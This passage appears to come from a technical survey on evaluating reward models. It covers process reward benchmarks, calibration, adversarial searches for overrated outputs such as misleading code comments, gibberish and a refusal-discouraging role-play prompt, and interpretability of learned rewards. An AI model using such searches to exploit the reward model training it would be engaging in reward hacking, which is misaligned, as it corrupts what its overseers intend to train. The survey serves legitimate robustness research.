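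Later results support the warning. Gadetsky and colleagues used ten process reward models to choose among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests ranged only from 60.0% to 60.8%, although perfect choices would have given 69.1%. Yet on ProcessBench, one of the ten, RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B, scores 26.6 and another, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scores 73.5. The researchers' own model, trained without labels, averages about 48 on ProcessBench and reached 60.1% accuracy when choosing among eight solutions.

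Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, varied the labels while keeping the model's design fixed:

| Training labels | Best-of-N | Guided search | ProcessBench | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps and final answers | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.8 | 65.4 |
| Final answers only | 74.2 | 69.5 | 56.2 | 61.6 |
| Steps only | 72.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 | 59.8 |

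Leaving out the step labels lowered the best-of-N score by 0.2 points and the ProcessBench score by 9.6. But the model trained only on step labels did worst in every practical use, so ProcessBench alone would also have been a poor basis for comparing the models.

Their design also shows a limitation of first-error tests, which stop at the first mistake and so give no credit for recognising a later repair. For each step, the model estimates the probability that the step breaks sound reasoning and the probability that it repairs faulty reasoning. Suppose the reasoning so far is sound with probability 0.9, and the next step has a 50% chance of breaking sound reasoning and a 20% chance of repairing faulty reasoning. The probability that the reasoning is sound then falls to $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.47$. A later correction can raise this score again, which matters for models that revise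 their work.

AgentProcessBench seems to show the opposite. Across its 20 models, accuracy on steps and accuracy in judging whether the whole run succeeded correlated at 0.81. The models are general language models ranging from 3 billion parameters to leading commercial systems, so overall ability probably drives both accuracies. The process reward models above are much closer in size, and their training labels differ more. Even in AgentProcessBench, some models with similar outcome accuracy differed markedly in step accuracy.

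Step labels can also improve on judging the outcome alone. Fan and colleagues had AI judges choose among eight attempts at each task from GAIA, a set of research questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 with extended reasoning was 56.6% accurate when it judged only success, and 64.2% accurate when its step labels were also used to choose among the attempts it judged successful. All five judges improved with step labels. However, the published percentages are all multiples of 1/53, which suggests that there were only 53 tasks and that DeepSeek's gain was four tasks.

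### Calibrating step scores

An evaluator who reads a step score as the chance of success can check it by sampling continuations from that step. *Know What You Don't Know* tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B this way on solutions to AIME competition problems by the small reasoning model R1-Qwen-7B. The calibration error (the average gap between stated and observed probability) was 0.508. Part of this error may arise because the score measures correctness, rather than from overconfidence. A correct step deserves a high correctness score even if the model writing the solution is unlikely to solve the problem.

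To correct the scores, the researchers sampled continuations for 500 training questions and retrained the output layer to predict several quantiles of the success rate. These included a cautious 10% quantile, for which the training loss penalises an overestimate nine times as heavily as an equal underestimate. With the median prediction, the error on AIME fell from 0.508 to 0.069. Rescaling all the scores identically worked less well because the overestimation varied with the question and the step. For Llama-3.2-1B, which solved about 0.4% of the AIME problems, the error fell to 0.004, but predicting failure every time would do about as well.

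Best-of-N needs only the ranking, so this correction matters more for deciding how many solutions to sample. If each has an independent chance $p$ of being right, the number needed for a 99% chance of at least one right answer is

$$n = \frac{\ln(0.01)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

rounded up. With $p = 0.1$ this is 44. A model that overestimates $p$ as 0.9 would stop after 2, which gives only a 19% chance. In the experiments, the uncorrected scores led to about one sample per question, with no gain over a single attempt. With corrected scores, R1-Qwen-7B reached 85.7% on the MATH500 problems using 31% of the samples, compared with 86.4% using all 64. On AIME the method saved almost nothing, because it rightly treated most problems as hard.

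Even a calibrated average doesn't show which individual scores to trust. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, trained a model called BetaPRM to estimate this as well. If 12 of 16 continuations succeed, ordinary training treats 0.75 as the exact answer. BetaPRM instead predicts a distribution over the chance of success, with mean $\mu$ and concentration $\kappa$, and training makes the observed count as probable as possible. The standard deviation is

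$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

With a mean of 0.8, a concentration of 3 gives an uncertainty of 0.2, and a concentration of 63 gives 0.05.

On four sets of mathematics problems with images, penalising uncertain steps raised average best-of-16 accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points over an ordinary process reward model, depending on the base model. Error detection hardly changed. Li and colleagues also used the uncertainty to stop sampling early or to restart a solution from a doubtful step, which cut token use by up to 34% and slightly raised accuracy. An uncertainty estimate based only on the ordinary model's score was less accurate and usually used more tokens, so the learned concentration contains extra information.

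### Matching the test to the use

For a tool that shows people where a solution goes wrong, the evaluator should use a first-error test in the tool's subject, with solutions of realistic length. The evaluator should report the two accuracies separately, because a missed error and a false alarm have different consequences.

When a reward model will choose among finished solutions and only the final answer matters, best-of-N with the intended policy is the right test. Majority voting is an essential baseline. In the GPRM paper, taking the most common of eight answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave 48.0% accuracy. Five process reward models did worse, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B only matched it.

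Evaluators should test a reward model in the search it is meant to guide and include the compute used for any lookahead. GPRM's smaller version beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by 2.1 points in best-of-8 selection but by 8.2 points in guided search. If the scores will also decide when to stop, evaluators should check their calibration on continuations from the policy used in the search.

If a reward model will be used for training, none of these tests can replace a short training run. When Gadetsky and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on step rewards alone, training collapsed within 50 iterations with a reward model fitted to human labels, but lasted the whole run with their unsupervised version. Before such a run, it helps to collect solutions that reach the right answer through a known mistake and check whether the mistaken steps score low. If they don't, training will reward the policy for repeating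 the mistakes.

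## Searching for outputs that a reward model overrates

Checking how a reward model scores known mistakes is useful, but training will also find mistakes that nobody thought of. As an earlier example showed, an overrated kind of response that starts as one in 10,000 can come to dominate a policy's output. A test set of 2,000 responses from the starting policy has an 82% chance of containing no such response, but best-of-1,000 sampling would pick one for almost 10% of prompts if the reward model scored that kind above all others. Evaluators therefore have to search for such responses deliberately.

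The search looks for responses that the reward model scores highly but that are bad by a standard independent of the model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an example from best-of-N sampling, in which a long answer full of mathematical steps scored at the 99.8th percentile although it was wrong and ignored the required format. A score should be judged high relative to other responses to the same prompt, because scores on different prompts don't share a zero point.

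### Rewording labelled pairs

The simplest search changes existing test pairs and checks whether the better response still scores higher. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 changes to pairs from RewardBench. Some wrap the text in a template, some imitate everyday noise such as typos, and some target code, mathematics or safety. They tested seven reward models that output scores and three generative ones, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives the accuracy of three of them before and after six of the changes:

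| Change | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | internlm2-20b-reward | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the text | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% | 95% → 95% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Letters swapped for lookalikes from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
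| A role-play prompt that discourages refusals | 91% → 90% | 87% → 32% | 92% → 89% |
| Misleading comments in code | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |

For the last row, the researchers added "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the wrong one. These comments don't affect what either program does, but two of the three models then preferred the wrong program more than half the time. Of the seven scoring models, the one that was most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

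Each pair keeps its original label, so nobody has to judge the new responses. Reusing the label is safe for code comments, but a language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a few by hand, so some of the lost accuracy may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning. A reversed ranking also doesn't show which score is wrong, since the reward model may have underrated the good response rather than overrated the bad one. The method finds only the weaknesses that its designers thought to test.

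Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model with a penalty on the squared difference between a response's score and its paraphrase's score. On the Chat Hard pairs, the average loss of accuracy across all the changes shrank from 16.6 points to 8.7. About half of that improvement came from accuracy on the original pairs falling from 70.6% to 66.4%. Accuracy on the changed pairs rose from 54.1% to 57.7%, but on safety pairs it fell slightly. When they used the new model to choose or train on responses, the results won up to 59% of comparisons against those from an ordinary reward model. The judge was the same language model that wrote the paraphrases, so human votes would be more convincing.

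### Steering the text with the reward model

A more active method generates new responses and uses the reward model's own scores to guide them. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, do this one token at a time:

1. Train a policy on the preference data with the labels flipped, so that it tends to write responses people would reject.
2. At each point in the response, list the policy's five most likely next tokens.
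3. Add each token in turn, score the unfinished response, and keep the token with the highest value of $\hat r + \alpha \log \pi^-$, where $\pi^-$ is the probability that the flipped policy gives to the token.
4. Count the finished response as a failure if it outscores the preferred response from the original pair.

The constant $\alpha$ sets how much weight the search gives to fluent text. Suppose one token has a score of 1.2 and a probability of 0.4, while another has a score of 1.5 and a probability of 0.1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the totals are 0.74 and 0.35, so the search picks the likelier token. With $\alpha = 0.1$, they are 1.11 and 1.27, so it picks the higher-scoring one. The scores are only a rough guide here because the reward model learned from complete responses.

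Pathmanathan and Huang tested reward models based on Mistral 7B that they had trained on two safety datasets. They used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check whether each new response was about as harmful as the rejected response it replaced. The method was clearly better than random changes or prompting a language model at finding good responses that the reward model underrates. It was less successful at finding overrated responses, with no clear advantage over those simpler methods. Considering ten tokens at each step instead of five produced more overrated responses but made the text less readable.

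For retraining, they generated failures in both directions from the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model was most confident. They added these to the data in the correct order, which made the dataset 10% larger, and trained a new model from scratch. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs per dataset, these drops could be due to chance. Fine-tuning the existing reward model on the new pairs alone worked much worse, with an accuracy of 51.5% on the second dataset.

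The retrained models were also less sensitive to padding, repetition, misspellings and capital letters on average, although their sensitivity to capital letters alone did not fall. According to the published formula, this test altered only the preferred responses, so it measured underrating. Gemini rated policies trained by PPO on the new reward model as less harmful, which is better evidence about overrating.

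### Training a policy to search

The most active method trains a policy to find failures. In Adv-RM, the method of Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, the policy earns

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} \hat r_1 - \lambda \hat r_2 & \text{if } \hat r_1 \text{ exceeds the starting policy's average for the prompt} \\ \hat r_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

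Here $\hat r_1$ is the reward model under test, and $\hat r_2$ is another reward model on the same scale. The constant $C$ is large enough that an output that fails the condition always gets a lower reward than one that meets it.

The weight $\lambda$ on the second model's score (unrelated to the KL penalty) was about 10, because maximizing simple disagreement can favor a response that both models score well. Suppose the two models score one response 3 and 1, and another 0.5 and −1. They disagree more about the first response, but both give it a positive score. With $\lambda = 10$, the first response gets −7 and the second gets 10.5, so the search favors the one that the second model scores badly. In an experiment with a gold reward model, an output counted as a success if the model under test scored it above average and the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average.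 Giving the two models equal weight cut the success rate from 93% to 16%.

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three released reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the new response and the judge preferred the one it was paired with. The last column shows the success rate of ordinary training that had simply continued for too long:

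| Reward model | Typical overrated response | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Overlong training, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeats the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Has gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Has no punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

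To test retraining, they used smaller reward models with 8 billion parameters. They added about 1,000 pairs in which an ordinary response was preferred to an overrated one, trained a new reward model, and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. According to AI judges, policies trained on the final reward model improved for two to three times as many steps as usual before getting worse. In the experiment with a gold model, the best score during training rose only slightly, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed (83.3% before, 84.0% after), although the retrained model was much harder to exploit.

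### Who confirms that a response is bad

For the Nemotron 70B model, human judges confirmed 83% of the attacks, while Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. If the human figure is right, Llama recognised at most 29% of the bad responses. Llama's figure is lower partly because an attack counted only if Llama preferred the same response whichever order the pair was shown in. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may also fool AI judges. The human figures for the two Nemotron models are uncertain by about 10 points, because people judged only about 50 pairs for each method.

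A judge's errors can also make two equally robust reward models look different. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, analyse this problem for attacks on chatbots. If a share $a$ of responses is really bad, the expected measured share is

$$\text{TPR} \times a + \text{FPR} \times (1-a)$$

where TPR is the share of bad responses that the judge catches and FPR is the share of good ones that it wrongly condemns. Let half of the responses be bad for both reward models. If the judge's rates are 90% and 30% on one model's responses, the measured share is 60%. If they are 76% and 16% on the other's, it is 46%. The judge is 80% accurate in both cases, so reporting its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the bias.

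Human judges should check a random sample of the outputs found for each reward model, mixed with ordinary responses, without seeing the scores. The ordinary responses show how often the judges wrongly flag a response as overrated. If the evaluator also claims to know why a response scores well, that explanation needs a separate test, such as changing only the suspected feature and scoring the response again. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used a counterfactual filter of this kind to arrive at six suspected biases from 50 pairs of responses.

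### Whether a policy would write it

A response can be both overrated and irrelevant to training. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a search that was not restricted to natural language. The search targeted Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first in the RewardBench 2 evaluation. With the stronger of two versions of the search, all 800 outputs scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts, by an average of 26 points. The outputs were obvious gibberish, so they were almost certainly bad. Random gibberish scored far below GPT-5's answers, so the search had found something specific to the reward model.

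Whether an ordinary policy would write such text depends on how unlikely it is at the start. From the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, a bad response $y'$ becomes more probable than an ordinary response $y$ only if

$$\frac{\hat r(x,y') - \hat r(x,y)}{\lambda} > \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)}$$

where $\lambda$ is now the weight of the KL penalty. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a response that starts out 100 times rarer than the ordinary one needs a score advantage of only 0.46. Now suppose that each token of a 2,048-token gibberish response is ten times less likely than a token of ordinary text. The advantage would have to be about 472, so 26 is nowhere near enough. Without a penalty the objective no longer rules gibberish out, but a policy can't learn to write something it never samples. The result is more worrying where outsiders can submit text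 for a reward model to rank.

The outputs that Adv-RM finds are probably closer to what training produces. The search started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model that Bukharin and colleagues later trained as a policy, and retraining the reward model on these outputs delayed the decline. An evaluator can check this more directly by computing each output's probability under the starting policy. Even an overrated output that the policy could write may do little damage, since some reward errors are harmless in training.

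### Counting finds fairly

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret unless the number of tries is also reported. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one method had 392 tries per prompt and its rival had one, with reported success rates of 89% and 31% respectively. They recommend comparing any elaborate attack with plain repeated sampling. For a reward model, the equivalent baseline is best-of-N sampling from the starting policy with the same number of tries.

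Each reward model also needs its own search. The responses Adv-RM found for one model transferred weakly at best to others, and not at all between the two Nemotron models, so testing a model on responses found for another would make it look more robust than it is. Every search should use the same prompts, computing budget and definition of a high score.

The evaluator should count types of fault as well as overrated responses, because a thousand overrated responses that all lack punctuation show only one fault. Bukharin and colleagues found that adding more than about 1,000 of the overrated responses they had found to the training data made the resulting policy worse, perhaps because the responses were so alike. The search can reasonably start with known biases. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, still found problems with length, flattery and overconfidence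 in five strong reward models. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) used a language model to propose and refine further candidate biases, and found that Skywork-V2-8B often favours redundant spacing and invented content.

### When a search finds nothing

If 300 independent tries find nothing, that search probably has less than a 1% chance of success per try. A different search may still succeed easily. For example, the retrained models withstood Adv-RM, but that result doesn't establish that they would withstand other searches.

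Ensembles are an imperfect measure of uncertainty, and here they push the search away from errors that the models share. If both reward models give a bad response a score of 3, the search receives a reward of $3 - 10 \times 3 = -27$. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked the Skywork model, the second model was Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. Both models were trained on HelpSteer2 data, so the search could easily have missed a fault that both learned from it.

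Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, instead train a detector on the reward model's internal activity while another policy searches for exploits. This method doesn't rely on a second reward model's score, but the detector may miss exploits unlike those the search has produced.

A good way to test the search itself is to plant a fault by training a copy of the reward model to favour outputs with some harmless quirk, then check whether the search finds it. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* measured how many planted biases its method recovers. If a search misses most planted faults, finding nothing in the real model is only weak evidence that the model has no faults.

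Compute limits how often developers can repeat this process. In Bukharin and colleagues' setup, standard RLHF took 224 GPU-hours and two rounds of Adv-RM took 672. It makes sense to start with rewording and a large best-of-N sample, then train a search policy only against reward models that pass those tests.

### What to report

The entries in the last column are invented, to show the level of detail that lets a reader compare two searches.

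| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Reward model, version and source of prompts | Model A, 500 new user prompts |
| Search budget | Method, tries per prompt and computing time | Trained policy, 4 tries per prompt, 192 GPU-hours |
| High score | The threshold, relative to the same prompt | Above the starting policy's average |
| Flagged | Prompts with at least one candidate | 300 of 500 |
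| Confirmation | Who judged, what they could see, and false alarms | Three people, scores hidden; 80 of 100 flagged responses judged bad, and 4 of 100 ordinary ones |
| Rate | Confirmed share of all prompts, with an interval and a baseline | 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, ±6 points; plain sampling with 4 tries, 3% |
| Plausibility | Confirmed finds that the policy could learn to write | 35 of 80 |
| Examples by type | A count and at least one complete response for each | 45 repeat the prompt, 25 add padding, 10 invent sources |
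| Gaps | Planted faults missed, shared training data, areas not searched | Missed 1 of 4 planted faults; searched only in English |

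## Finding out what reward networks attend to in games and control tasks

A search can find behaviour that a reward function overrates, but it may not show which part of the input raised the score. Inspecting the function can show this, and can also reveal faults that don't yet affect any policy.

In CartPole, a simple simulated task, a policy moves a cart to balance a pole. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023), Kalra and Brown used a true reward of 1 for each step with the pole within 12° of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre, and fitted a reward to comparisons between runs of a random policy. The pole usually fell long before the cart went out of range, so the comparisons contained little information about the cart's position, and the learned reward had no clear rule for it. A policy trained on that reward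 still did well from the usual starting positions near the centre, so watching it would not have exposed the fault.

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) also expect rewards to be easier to understand than policies. A passenger who can't predict a driver's turns may still know that the car is going to the airport. They expect this difference in difficulty to grow as policies become more capable, because human objectives will stay about as complex as they are now. But a large network can compute a simple objective in a complicated way, so the argument is mainly a reason to try interpreting reward networks.

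### Saliency maps and altered inputs

A saliency map shows how sensitive the reward is to each part of the input. The simplest kind uses the gradient, $|\partial R/\partial x_i|$, for each pixel $x_i$. To make an occlusion map, an evaluator blurs one region of the image at a time and records how much the reward changes. This method suits video games, where objects cover many pixels. Either map can suggest what the network depends on, and the evaluator can test this by altering the input by hand.

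Michaud and colleagues tried these tools on networks that they had fitted directly to the true reward, using an expert policy's behaviour. This is easier than learning from human judgements, so one might expect few surprises. In their gridworld CoinFlipGoal, an agent receives a reward of 1 when it reaches and covers a goal block, which starts in one of two corners. The game's code checks whether the agent has moved onto a block that was visible before the move. But the learned reward's gradient was large almost only in the image after the move. The researchers guessed that the network used a shortcut. Since the agent hides the goal by covering it, the network could output 1 whenever no goal was visible and 0 otherwise. They tested this with images that never occur in the game:

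| Altered input | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| Two goals, with the agent on one | 1 | About 0 |
| Many goals, with the agent on one | 1 | Strongly negative |

The results confirmed that the learned reward relied on the shortcut, yet policies trained on it did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, even in a new environment with two goals. This is probably because the learned reward is lower when more goals are visible. With two goals it is slightly negative until the agent covers one, then rises to about 0, so the agent still gains reward by reaching a goal. Michaud and colleagues point out that the reward would fail badly if the environment contained an object that removed every goal, because the agent would go to that object instead.

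The maps showed something similar in two Atari games. In Breakout, the reward network depended mostly on the ball's position. In Seaquest, it depended mostly on the score display, which changes as soon as the player scores. (Breakout's display changes one step too late to help.) Hiding the display made the learned Seaquest reward much noisier, but a policy trained on that reward still earned 540 points, 58% of what a policy trained on the true reward earned with the display hidden. With the display visible, the policy trained on the learned reward earned 712 points, or 41%. The maps correctly identified a feature unrelated to the task, but they were a poor guide to how much it would harm the policy.

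One reason is that a saliency map treats every change in output as equally important, whether or not it affects the best policy. A gradient also describes only tiny changes to the input. If the reward is flat near a goal, its gradient with respect to distance is zero there, even though distance determines the reward over the whole map. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) used counterfactuals to test claims based on saliency maps of Atari policies, and concluded that such maps are better for exploring than for explaining. This also applies to reward networks, where a saliency map can suggest a hypothesis that can only be tested by altering the input.

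Altering a reward network's inputs can produce impossible images, and the network's output on those may not matter. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, change the agent's actions instead, so every alternative can really happen. They start from a state in an ordinary run and search for a short sequence of actions that is similar to the original but has a clearly different average reward. For example, if a car gets a reward of 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, the reward function may penalise swerving or getting close to the next lane.

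In one small environment, these pairs helped a second neural network predict the learned reward on new behaviour. That network stood in for a person and received 46 hand-made features, so the experiment doesn't show that people would learn as much. Shaping can also give different rewards to two sequences that end in different states, even if the underlying goal favours neither.

### Accurate rewards that depend on the wrong features

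Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found cases where the wrong features did ruin the policy. They fitted rewards for three simulated robot tasks to 52,326 comparisons, labelled with the true reward:

| Task | Test accuracy | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
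|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The learned reward gave this behaviour 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the successful policy, so the fault was in the reward rather than the training algorithm. Saliency maps showed that the reward had a small positive gradient with respect to joint speed, which was weakly correlated with success in the training data. Spinning produced very high joint speeds, so even a small gradient added a lot of reward. With invented numbers, a gradient of 0.01 over a range of 300 adds 3 to the reward, while a gradient of 1 over a range of 0.5 adds only 0.5. An evaluator therefore needs to know how far each feature can vary as well as how steep its gradient is.

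Tien and colleagues then removed the irrelevant features, including the joint speeds, and trained again. Performance on the reaching task improved greatly, which supports the explanation from the maps. Performance on the feeding task didn't improve, because the main fault there involved a relevant feature. Most training runs brought the spoon to the mouth from the front, and the network learned to reward a lower signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's instead of a smaller distance. The reward therefore kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth and moved behind the person's head. A map showing only the size of the gradient would correctly highlight the spoon's position but miss this fault, which a plot of reward against position would show.

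### Decision trees as surrogates and as rewards

A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to the network's outputs. *Explaining Reward Functions in Markov Decision Processes* (Russell and Santos, 2019) uses decision trees as surrogates, which predict the reward by applying a series of tests to the state. Michaud and colleagues describe the method as ranking features in two ways. Gini importance measures how useful each feature is to the tree's splits across all states. LIME fits a simple model around a single state to find which features matter there. If the two rankings are well correlated, Russell and Santos consider the explanation trustworthy.

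The gridworld shortcut shows why a close fit isn't enough. The network was responding to whether a goal was visible, but a tree that split on whether the agent was on the goal would still match the learned reward on ordinary moves. The tree would predict the wrong reward in the cases an evaluator needs to know about.

Kalra and Brown avoid this problem by making the tree itself the reward. So that they can train it on comparisons in the usual way, each question gives a probability of going left instead of a definite answer:

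$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

$x$ is the state, $w$ and $b$ are learned during training, and $\beta$ controls how sharp the decision is. The CartPole tree had three decision nodes and four leaves. A plot of the probabilities against pole angle and cart position showed a boundary for the angle but no clear boundary at the edges of the track.

The tree's reward has a soft version, which averages over all the endings and is usually easier to train on, and a hard version, which follows only the most likely path and is easier to read. If a state has a 60% chance of reaching an ending worth 1 and a 40% chance of reaching one worth 0, its soft reward is 0.6 and its hard reward is 1. Someone who reads the hard tree but trains on the soft one is therefore reading an approximation of the reward used in training. With images, each question in the tree is a small network over pixels,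 so Kalra and Brown show a series of states ordered by the network's output, and a person has to guess what the question is.

### Choosing a readable equivalent before plotting

Researchers can also plot the reward over states directly, without a surrogate. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) does this for a learned component of the reward that was supposed to depend on how close a robot arm was to a laptop, plotting it over the space the arm can reach. After learning from corrections to the arm's movement, every model gave high values near where the laptop and a cup had started. With corrections that moved the laptop away, one type of model learned values similar to the true ones. When the state has many dimensions, researchers must first project it onto a plane, as *FLoRA* (2025) does to compare true and learned rewards for closing a drawer. Such a projection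 can distort distances, so it is better for spotting broad differences than for working out what rule the reward follows.

Even in a small environment, potential shaping can make a raw plot misleading. Take four squares in a row, A to D, where moving from C to D pays 1 and every other move pays 0. Shape this reward with a discount factor of 0.9 and potentials of 0, 5, 2 and 4:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
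|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 4.5 |
| B to A | 0 | −5 |
| B to C | 0 | −3.2 |
| C to B | 0 | 2.5 |
| C to D | 1 | 2.6 |
| D to C | 0 | −2.2 |

A reader of the last column would probably think that B was the goal, although both rewards have the same best policy.

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, therefore look for the simplest equivalent reward and plot that instead. They add a shaping term to the learned reward and adjust its potential to minimise one of two costs:

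$$J_{\text{sparse}} = \mathbb{E}\big[|r'(s,a,s')|\big], \qquad J_{\text{smooth}} = \mathbb{E}\big[|r'_t - r'_{t+1}|\big]$$

Here $r'$ is the reward after the adjustment. The first cost function favours rewards near zero on most moves, and the second favours rewards that change little from one step to the next. Each also has a version with $\log(1+|x|)$ in place of $|x|$. In the four-square example, the average absolute reward is 0.17 before shaping and 3.33 after, and no potential brings it below 0.17. The method needs only the learned reward's outputs, so it works with any network. Canonical forms, which the distances use, also pick one reward from each equivalent group, but they aren't designed to make it readable.

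Jenner and Gleave first tested the method on 10-by-10 gridworlds. One reward gave 1 at a goal in the corner and 0 elsewhere, and another favoured a diagonal path to the goal. They added three kinds of shaping to each, including shaping with random potentials, and recovered something close to the original reward every time.

Learned rewards were much harder to simplify. After preprocessing, gridworld rewards fitted to comparisons still looked noisy, and those recovered by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning differed even more from the true reward. In mountain car, where a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill, preprocessing made learned rewards clearly simpler but left some noise. It had removed the shaping from hand-written mountain car rewards, so the remaining noise probably reflects errors in what the network had learned.

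The simplified plot doesn't show how the network computes its output. A network might calculate the distance to a goal at every step, while the plot shows a single reward at the goal. The two are equivalent for predicting the best policy, but the difference matters to someone who wants to know which features the network uses. It also matters for predicting a real training run because, as Jenner and Gleave note, shaping affects how easy a reward is to optimise.

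As with EPIC, the result depends on the choice of transitions. The mountain car plots use expert runs, so they would not show a fault in a part of the track that experts never visit.

### Tests on large robot reward models

Most of these experiments used small networks and simple environments. Current reward models for robots are often large vision-language models that score a video against an instruction, and researchers have begun to test them with altered inputs too. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied Robometer, a general-purpose robot reward model, on a task where a robot must open the middle drawer. Robometer scored successes above failures 85% of the time, but above runs that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Those runs made up about 17% of the failures, so they had little effect on the overall figure.

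To find out why, the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer. Robometer still gave higher scores to runs that opened the middle one, so its scores depended on the kind of task but not on which drawer the instruction named. The researchers then re-rendered the video of each simulated run with every object that the instruction didn't name kept in its starting position, and rescored it. The average score of wrong-drawer runs fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while that of successful runs hardly changed (0.64 to 0.61).

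Training confirmed that the fault mattered. These are the changes in simulation, in percentage points, and the share of wrong-drawer failures when the policies ran on a real robot:

| Reward used for training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures | Wrong-drawer failures on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | 24.2% |
| Robometer on altered frames | +14.1 | +1.9 | 10.8% |
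| Simulator's measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | 10.0% |

The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of the real trials. Re-rendering the frames without putting the objects back did not fix this, so the change came from the objects' positions.

Luo and colleagues also link scores to policy behaviour, which saliency maps do not. On the drawer task, they predict that a kind of failure will become more common if its average score exceeds the average over all the starting policy's runs. Wrong-drawer runs scored above that average with the ordinary frames (0.61 against 0.32) but below it with the altered ones (0.19 against 0.27). They used a related rule for a block-stacking task. The predictions held in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of them before training.

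The evidence covers only two tasks, and the repair assumes that other objects shouldn't affect the reward. If the robot knocked over a vase while opening the drawer, the altered frames would show the vase upright, so the reward computed from them could miss damage that the original might have penalised.

A broader test found similar problems in other models. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. When a robot put an object in the wrong place, even the specialised reward models recognised the loss of progress at most half the time. For some runs, the researchers changed only the camera view. Nearly every evaluator was less accurate when the view hid the decisive evidence. When the view showed none of the task, most evaluators that compared two images at a time still reported progress.

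Robometer did fairly well in one part of this benchmark, where few failed runs, including those with a wrong object or destination, scored as high as a typical completed run. It still confused the drawers, so an evaluator should repeat the altered-input tests on runs from the policy and task being evaluated.

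## Finding out what language-model reward models respond to

A reward model for text can give a response a higher score because of a word, tone or layout that has nothing to do with the response's quality. An evaluator can look for these effects by changing the text and measuring how the score changes, or by breaking the network's activity into parts that people can interpret. As with saliency maps of images, an explanation based on the network's activity is only a hypothesis until someone changes that activity and checks the effect on the score.

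### Scoring every one-token answer

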